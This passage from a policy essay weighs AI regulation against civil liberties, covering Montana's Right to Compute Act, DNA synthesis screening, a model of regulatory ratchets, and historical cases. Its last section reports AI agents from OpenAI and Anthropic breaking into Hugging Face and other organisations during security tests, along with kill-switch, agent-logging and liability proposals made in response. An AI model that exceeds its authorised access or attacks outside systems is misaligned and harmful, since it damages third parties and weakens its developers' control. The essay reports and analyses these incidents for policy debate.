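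The Act has weaknesses, though. It protects computing "for lawful purposes" without defining that phrase, so a state that made unlicensed training a crime could argue that such training was no longer lawful. A court might well reject that argument, because accepting it would make the Act nearly meaningless. The Act also doesn't specify who can sue or what they could win. And it is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or pass an exception, unless judges agreed that the state constitution already protected the right. No court appears to have applied the Act yet.

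The Act's only safety duty is that anyone who uses AI to make important decisions at a critical infrastructure facility, such as a power plant or water system, must write a reasonable risk management policy. They can write it after they start using the system, and the Act sets no deadline or penalty. They must consider a recognised framework in the policy. One that the Act lists is "ISO/IEC 4200", which apparently means the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

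According to MultiState, the original bill also required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed this requirement. Critics of surveillance had little reason to oppose it, because the operator would have controlled the off switch. It would not have involved monitoring anyone or given the state control over the facility.

### Who has copied it

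The Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, "had a hand in the drafting" of the bill, according to *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* (Boeh, 2025). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, then produced its own version, the *Right to Compute Act*. It copies the right and the test almost word for word but leaves out the infrastructure duty. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) credits Montana's law with helping to inspire ALEC's version.

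Few states have followed. Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025 that stops local governments from restricting the computing people do at home. In New Hampshire, the House killed a constitutional amendment in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025). The House passed an ordinary bill in March, but the Senate referred it for further study in May, as the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) shows. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was still in committee in March 2026.

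Ohio's bill passed committee in June 2026, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page showed no vote by the full House as of August. The bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, would bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, which could still pass a licensing law. In *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025), the Reason Foundation supports the idea but considers the exceptions for deepfakes and public nuisances too broad.

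The dispute in Ohio may turn out to be more about data centres than AI safety. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) lists only one opposing witness, from the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group. Donaldson's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026) reports that in November Ohio voters approved all 21 local ballot measures to restrict or ban data centres. If the bill passed, towns might have to defend those measures under the new test.

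### What the Act would and would not stop

The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* calls a right to compute a "firewall" against officials who want to decide who may use computing power. Such a right would not stop most of the proposals that alarm civil libertarians.

| Proposal | Would Montana's Act stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Montana licence for training large models | Perhaps | The state would have to show that nothing milder would work |
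| The June 2026 export order to Anthropic, or the Chip Security Act | No | The Act does not override federal law |
| A cloud provider's own identity check | No | The Act binds only state and local government |
| A police request for someone's chat logs | Probably not | Reading the logs does not stop anyone from using a computer |

Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, so a dispute over a state licence would be about whether the licence was narrow enough. A licence for training runs above 10^26 FLOP might survive, while a permit for home servers almost certainly would not. If Montana later lowered its threshold, it would have to justify the new one too. That requirement is the best argument for the Act, because it makes it legally harder to extend a rule from companies to individuals.

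In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault imagine the state telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without approval. They concede that California's SB 1047 was aimed only at the largest developers, but say it would have set a precedent for regulating smaller machines. The Act could block such a rule in Montana, but not if Congress passed it. The plans that come closest to monitoring ordinary owners, such as MIRI's, are national or international.

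The Act also protects computing but not privacy. It applies to government actions that restrict how people use their machines. A rule that required people to register before owning a chip would probably count as a restriction, but a programme that quietly recorded what people did with their chips might not.

### Resilience and defensive acceleration

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also opposed licensing, propose a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to pursue *resilience*, which means preparing society so that a shock such as a leaked model does less damage. They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, which includes licences, export controls and bans on open weights.

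Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when someone asks a model for a persuasive email, it cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. Access to the user's search history could help, but would be bad for both privacy and security. They therefore want most defences to be where the attack arrives, such as in email filters and in browsers that block malicious sites. This still involves some monitoring, since email filters scan everyone's incoming messages, but a filter works on behalf of the recipient and does not have to report anyone.

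Several of the critics' recommendations, such as incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, are already in SB 53. The critics also want governments to collect evidence of how people use and misuse AI, which might require new rules for companies. Statistics about groups of users, like those from Anthropic's Clio, could supply much of this evidence without naming anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their other policies, publishing open models and having several competing regulators, would make a superintelligent system harder to control, even as they spread power more widely. They accept this risk because they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face during a test, which makes such misalignment look somewhat less speculative.

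Buterin takes superintelligence more seriously. His *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, would speed up technologies that make attacks harder without putting anyone in charge, such as secure software, air filtration and vaccines. Bostrom favours this too. But Buterin doubts that better defences would be enough if superintelligence were only a few years away, so he keeps a worldwide chip shutdown in reserve.

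### AI-assisted attacks on software

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders have to find the flaws before attackers do, write patches and get people to install them. AI helps a great deal with the first two tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Google's use of language models to test open-source software and argue that automated bug-finding tends to favour defenders.

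Installing patches takes longer. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017, but the worm still disrupted hospitals across England that May, because many computers did not have the update. Suppose that a flaw affects a million machines and owners patch half of the remaining ones each month:

still vulnerable after 4 months = 1,000,000 × (1/2)^4 = 62,500

still vulnerable after 7 months = 1,000,000 × (1/2)^7 ≈ 7,800

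Open-weight models took about four to seven months to catch up in 2026. Protecting over 90 per cent of potential victims would be a great success against ordinary crime. It would be less reassuring if the last 7,800 machines controlled water pumps and power stations, where operators often avoid updates because they cannot easily shut the equipment down.

A government could speed this up by regulating software makers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, requires manufacturers to provide security updates. Its main requirements are due to take effect in December 2027. Regulators enforce the act by inspecting products, so they need no information about users.

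Defenders get their head start of four to seven months only if a developer withholds its best hacking model from the public, which may require identity checks like OpenAI's. Releasing the model to everyone at once would avoid the checks, but attackers would get it as soon as defenders did.

### Help with a pathogen

A chatbot can explain how to make a virus, but an attacker still needs the DNA. In *synthesis screening*, companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who is buying. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such controls to limits on AI models because the controls work no matter where the attacker got the instructions.

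A synthetic DNA supplier may record a scientist's name, institution and orders, and ask about the purpose of a suspicious order. But far fewer people buy synthetic DNA than use chatbots, which have about a billion users, and screening DNA orders doesn't involve reading anyone's chats. Replacing chat monitoring with DNA screening would be a large gain for privacy.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders is not yet a reliable safeguard. In an experiment that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The American screening framework of that year applied only to purchases made with federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, so a law requiring every supplier to screen could take effect fairly quickly.

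AI also makes screening harder. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing defences against bioterrorism will also work when attackers use AI. But in 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Screening remained effective only because someone found and fixed the weakness first.

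Small DNA-making machines could undermine screening the way home computers undermine a compute cap. If laboratories and hobbyists can print DNA themselves, governments will have to build the checks into the machines or track who owns them.

Vaccines are the next line of defence. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but nobody in Britain received a fully tested Covid vaccine outside a trial until 11 months later. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days. If infections doubled every five days and nothing else slowed them, one case would become about a million in that time (20 doublings).

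Buterin's interest in air filtration makes sense because filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps work against viruses nobody has identified yet, and they collect no data about people. But fitting them in enough schools, offices and trains would take years and a lot of public money. Testing sewage can give early warning without naming anyone, since each sample mixes waste from thousands of people. Once an outbreak spreads, governments tend to turn to contact tracing and quarantine, which do track individuals.

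### Punishing acts and restraining governments

Many critics would rather punish harmful acts than regulate tools. Morabito makes this argument for ALEC, and Patel wants to ban destructive uses of AI and limit how the government may use it. Police would investigate particular suspects, with warrants, and leave everyone else alone.

Prosecution works best against people who fear prison and whom police can reach. The threat of an American prosecution does little to deter a hacker protected by a foreign government, or someone willing to die in a pandemic they start. Prosecution is also harder when an AI agent does the hacking. In August 2026, Techdirt's *cfaa* page reported that an appeals court had treated a person, not the AI agent, as the one who accesses a computer under the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It may be hard to tell which person that is, especially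 when an agent hacks someone while pursuing a harmless goal. Hacking laws generally require intent, so nobody may be guilty. Civil liability, which Buterin favours, could fill some of that gap by making companies pay for damage they did not intend.

Limits on government address the claims about extension and abuse more directly than a right to compute does, though they would not stop an attack. In 2025 Montana also barred its state and local agencies from buying personal electronic data that they would otherwise need a warrant or similar order to obtain. A legislature could attach the same kind of limit to a safety rule, for example by forbidding police to search DNA suppliers' records without a court order. A state law would not bind the FBI or the NSA, so Congress would have to set limits for them.

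## Whether modest oversight now prevents harsher surveillance after a catastrophe

Some supporters of AI regulation argue that anyone who fears surveillance should want modest rules now, because governments write far harsher ones after a disaster. Opponents reply that modest rules give a frightened government something to expand. Both sides can cite the US response to the September 2001 attacks.

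### The argument for acting early

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in 2024, urged governments to act within eighteen months. It warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing disasters. The company wanted developers to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, and outsiders to have some way to check their accuracy. It also said any rules should be "as surgical as possible".

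Anthropic made this argument about progress and effectiveness and did not mention surveillance, but it applies at least as strongly to liberty. When legislators draft a law in a quiet year, civil-liberties groups have time to find its faults. After an attack that kills thousands, few politicians want to vote against a security bill. Nobody yet knows which measure would have stopped the attackers, so broad powers over everyone look prudent.

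Early oversight could protect liberty by preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe happened anyway, regulators who had spent years reading incident reports would be more likely to find the cause and fix only that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies partly on this second argument in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that Anthropic backed disclosure laws such as SB 53 so that legislators could later use the evidence to target the most worrying risks precisely.

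### The ratchet

The opposing argument draws on *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 book by the economic historian Robert Higgs. Higgs found that the US government grew suddenly during the two world wars and the Great Depression, and gave up only some of its new powers after each. He called this the "ratchet effect". Econlib's *Government Growth* explains that wartime powers survived in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Another Econlib article counts the surveillance that followed the September 2001 attacks as a later case of the effect.

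Higgs describes what remains after a crisis, but critics of early oversight also need to show that governments expand more in a crisis when they already have tools such as a register of chips or an agency with inspectors. A study of "compounded" crises by the economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall, summarised by the Independent Institute, comes close to showing this. Fear of Nazi Germany led the United States to create its nuclear weapons programme, and fear of the Soviet Union then led it to enlarge the programme. But Coyne and Hall also try to explain why the arsenal shrank from the mid-1960s, so such expansion can sometimes be reversed. The F. A. Hayek Program, a research centre, notes that a crisis alone is not enough in Higgs's theory, because ideology also matters.

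Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026) that McCarthyism and the NSA's response to terrorism were not worth the loss of freedom, although there were many Soviet spies and the terrorists were real. He worries that people will use safety as a reason to leave AI to the government or a few laboratories, and doubts that centralized means can lead to a decentralized future.

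Barak's McCarthy example supports the claim that governments later expand early oversight, although he does not make that claim himself and still wants safeguards. The Smith Act, which Congress passed in 1940, before the Cold War began, made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. In 1949, prosecutors used it to convict eleven leaders of the American Communist Party. The Supreme Court sharply narrowed the law in 1957.

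Amodei's essay gives critics some newer evidence. In 2024 his company was asking mainly for disclosure and better safety practices. By June 2026, though no catastrophe had occurred, Amodei wanted compulsory tests and for the government to be able to block models, and he hoped to prepare for an even faster response to new dangers. These stricter rules would still apply to companies, however, and the same essay proposes new limits on the state, including a ban on buying Americans' data in bulk from brokers.

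The ratchet also strengthens the case for prevention. If governments never fully give up their crisis powers, avoiding the crisis is worth more.

### Comparing the costs to liberty

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. It counts only losses of liberty and leaves out deaths and economic damage. The terms are:

- *p*, the chance of a catastrophe without oversight
- *q*, the chance of a catastrophe with oversight
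- *m*, the liberty cost of modest oversight
- *H*, the liberty cost of a harsh surveillance regime
- *r*, the chance that oversight turns harsh without a catastrophe

The model assumes that a catastrophe always leads to the harsh regime. Without oversight, the expected cost is therefore *pH*. With oversight, people pay *m* for certain and may also end up with the harsh regime, either after a catastrophe or through gradual expansion. Oversight is better for liberty if:

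m + qH + (1 − q)rH < pH

Solving for *r* gives:

r < (p − q − m/H) ÷ (1 − q)

Suppose that oversight halves the chance of a catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, and that a harsh regime takes away 20 times as much liberty as modest oversight (*m* = 1 and *H* = 20). The expected loss of liberty is 0.2 × 20 = 4 without oversight and 1 + 2 + 18*r* with it, so oversight preserves more liberty only if *r* is under 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. If the model covers ten years, that is less than 0.6 per cent a year.

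| Change to the example | Oversight wins if *r* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.6% |
| Oversight cuts the chance of catastrophe to 5% | 10.5% |
| Oversight cuts it only to 15% | 0%, so it can at best break even |
| The harsh regime costs 100 | 10% |
| Modest oversight costs 2 | 0%, so it can at best break even |
| Catastrophe is a tenth as likely (2% without oversight, 1% with it) | Oversight always loses |

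The last row explains much of the disagreement. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely will see no gain for liberty in preventing one, even if oversight never expands. Fear of a police state can be a reason for or against oversight, because both a catastrophe and gradual expansion can lead to the harsh regime. However large *H* becomes, *r* still has to be below 11.1 per cent in this example.

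Nobody has a good estimate of *p*, and *q* is even harder to estimate because it depends on whether the rules work. The value of *m* varies more predictably with the type of rule. A disclosure law barely burdens users, so it can be worthwhile even if it prevents very little, but then a small chance of expansion could outweigh the benefit. If *m* were 0.1 and the law cut the risk only from 20 to 19 per cent, *r* would have to stay below about 0.6 per cent. Legislators have some control over *r*, since they can write thresholds into statute, add expiry dates and restrict who sees the records.

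Among other gaps, the model assumes that the harsh regime is equally harsh in every case, whereas both arguments are mainly about how earlier oversight would change its harshness. If existing tools let a government go further after a catastrophe, so that the regime costs 30 instead of 20, oversight can at best break even. If regulators' experience keeps the reaction narrow and the cost falls to 10, *r* can be as high as 11.1 per cent.

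In the model, a government without an oversight law also turns harsh only after a catastrophe. The June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests otherwise, since officials issued it under an export law. According to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Chilson and Thierer called the order an "escalation of government intervention". If a government without an oversight law has a 5 per cent chance of turning harsh when no catastrophe occurs, the expected loss from having no oversight rises from 4 to 4.8, and *r* can be as high as 10 per cent.

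Finally, measuring liberty with a single number leaves out who loses it. A rule that burdens five companies could have the same *m* as one that exposes a million people's messages.

### Section 215 and the phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, is a good test of both arguments because it expanded a modest existing power. Since 1998 the FBI had been able to ask a secret court for records from transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, but only if it had specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. Section 215 extended this power to "any tangible things" held by anyone and removed the requirement for specific facts.

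The NSA started collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001, on the president's authority alone. In 2006 the government persuaded the secret court to approve the programme under Section 215. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders.

The ratchet argument explains much of this. Congress created the secret court in 1978 to restrain spying on Americans, and 28 years later the court approved the collection of nearly everyone's phone records. But the programme had already run for four and a half years without the court or Section 215, so repealing the 1998 power in advance would probably not have stopped it.

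The powers later shrank. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The next year, an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection, and Congress banned it in the USA Freedom Act. The replacement left the records with phone companies and let the NSA request those connected to particular targets. The NSA still gathered more than 500 million call records under the new system in 2017, and shut it down in 2019 after technical problems. Congress let Section 215 expire in March 2020, except for investigations that had already begun.

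Bulk collection lasted from 2001 to 2015, and the public knew about it for only about the last two years. This supports the prevention argument's assumption that a catastrophe can quickly lead to severe and secret surveillance. It also supports the critics' view that such surveillance continues after the evidence no longer supports it, though in this case it eventually ended.

Modest regulation might have prevented the September 11 attacks. American regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors only afterwards. If they had done so in the 1990s, the hijackers would have found it much harder to take control of the planes, and the rule would have required no data about passengers. The hijackers might have found another method, but advocates of early oversight have this kind of rule in mind.

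### Thalidomide and the drug regulators

The sedative thalidomide shows what can happen when regulation exists before a disaster. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and in Britain in 1958, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Britain did not require companies to get new drugs approved. The United States had required them to submit evidence of safety since 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the evidence for thalidomide was inadequate and kept asking for more. The drug never went on sale in the United States, though the company gave samples to doctors, and the FDA knew of only 17 affected American babies.

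Existing regulation thus greatly reduced the harm, but it did not prevent a strong reaction. A Senate bill to tighten drug regulation had been making little progress before Kelsey's refusal became front-page news in July 1962. Congress passed a stronger version unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it that October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Britain, which had suffered far more, set up a voluntary scheme in 1963 and did not pass its main drug law until 1968.

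Having an agency in place did make rapid expansion easier, as critics say, but the expansion mostly affected drug companies and did not lead to surveillance of patients. Patients lost some freedom because new medicines took longer to reach them, but they also gained a right, because the 1962 law generally required researchers to get the consent of people in drug trials.

An AI catastrophe could resemble either the thalidomide disaster or the September 11 attacks. Thalidomide was a dangerous product that companies could stop selling. The September 11 attackers were hidden individuals, and governments responded by looking for individuals. If an AI company lost control of its own model, the obvious response would be to regulate the company. But voters would want to know who else had a copy of the model if one person had downloaded it and used it to make a pathogen.

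### After the Hugging Face break-in

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Senate testimony that about 700 AI agents helped break into Hugging Face during an OpenAI security test in July 2026. The break-in can show how governments react to a serious scare, but not how they react to a catastrophe.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

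The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). These thresholds exclude individuals, but the grounds for acting are broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" means that a model carries out a risky action its developer did not intend, according to Rozen's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. The bill might not cover the event that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems a company offers to others.

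Other members of Congress asked questions first. Fifty-one House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). At a hearing later that month, Hawley suggested making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. The law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure.

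The Stop Rogue AI Act could affect more people. Under the bill, a federal standards agency would write guidelines for any organisation that uses AI agents, covering continuous inventories of agents and tamper-proof logs of what they do. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the guidelines would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. One of its sponsors, Representative Josh Gottheimer, wants companies to "know exactly who's behind" the agents on their networks. If an employee runs the agent, its log is also a record of that employee's work. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar idea from Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, though he may not have been responding to the break-in.

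California's November lawsuit asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If so, the state knew little about OpenAI's incidents even with a disclosure law in force. That makes it less likely that such laws will give legislators the evidence they need for a narrow response.

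In October the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information under the AI Act. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the Act's enforcement. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Act exempts research, so lawyers dispute whether it covers break-ins during internal tests.

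| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Target | Possible effect on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Developers of the largest commercial systems | Users could lose access |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed in the House | Organisations that use AI agents | Logs could record employees' work |
| Senator Mark Warner's bill to vet sellers of AI agents | Proposed in the Senate | Sellers of AI agents | None evident |
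| Letters and Hawley's inquiry | Sent or opened | OpenAI and Anthropic | None evident |
| California's lawsuit | In court | OpenAI | None evident |
| European Commission's requests and planned investigations | Reviewing replies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Companies could monitor users more |

Every measure in the table targets organisations, and none requires a government to watch the public. Sabin reports that the federal executive branch was urging other countries that September to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. This is evidence against the idea that any frightening event will quickly produce surveillance. But surveillance was easy to avoid in this case, because the agents belonged to a company and nobody died. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced the same month, shows that some legislators already wanted to go much further.

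Comparing Europe with the United States gives some support to the prevention argument. The Commission already had a law, so it responded with questions under existing procedures. Congress had no comparable law, and its first proposal was a new shutdown power. However, the Commission could already order a company to take a model off the market, so it had less reason to ask for new powers. Europe may simply have adopted the stronger power before the scare.

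The Commission asked about security, outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", according to a statement by Henna Virkkunen, the official in charge, in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The last request also gives the critics something to watch, because it could cover customers, who had no part in the break-in, and not only a company's own staff and agents.
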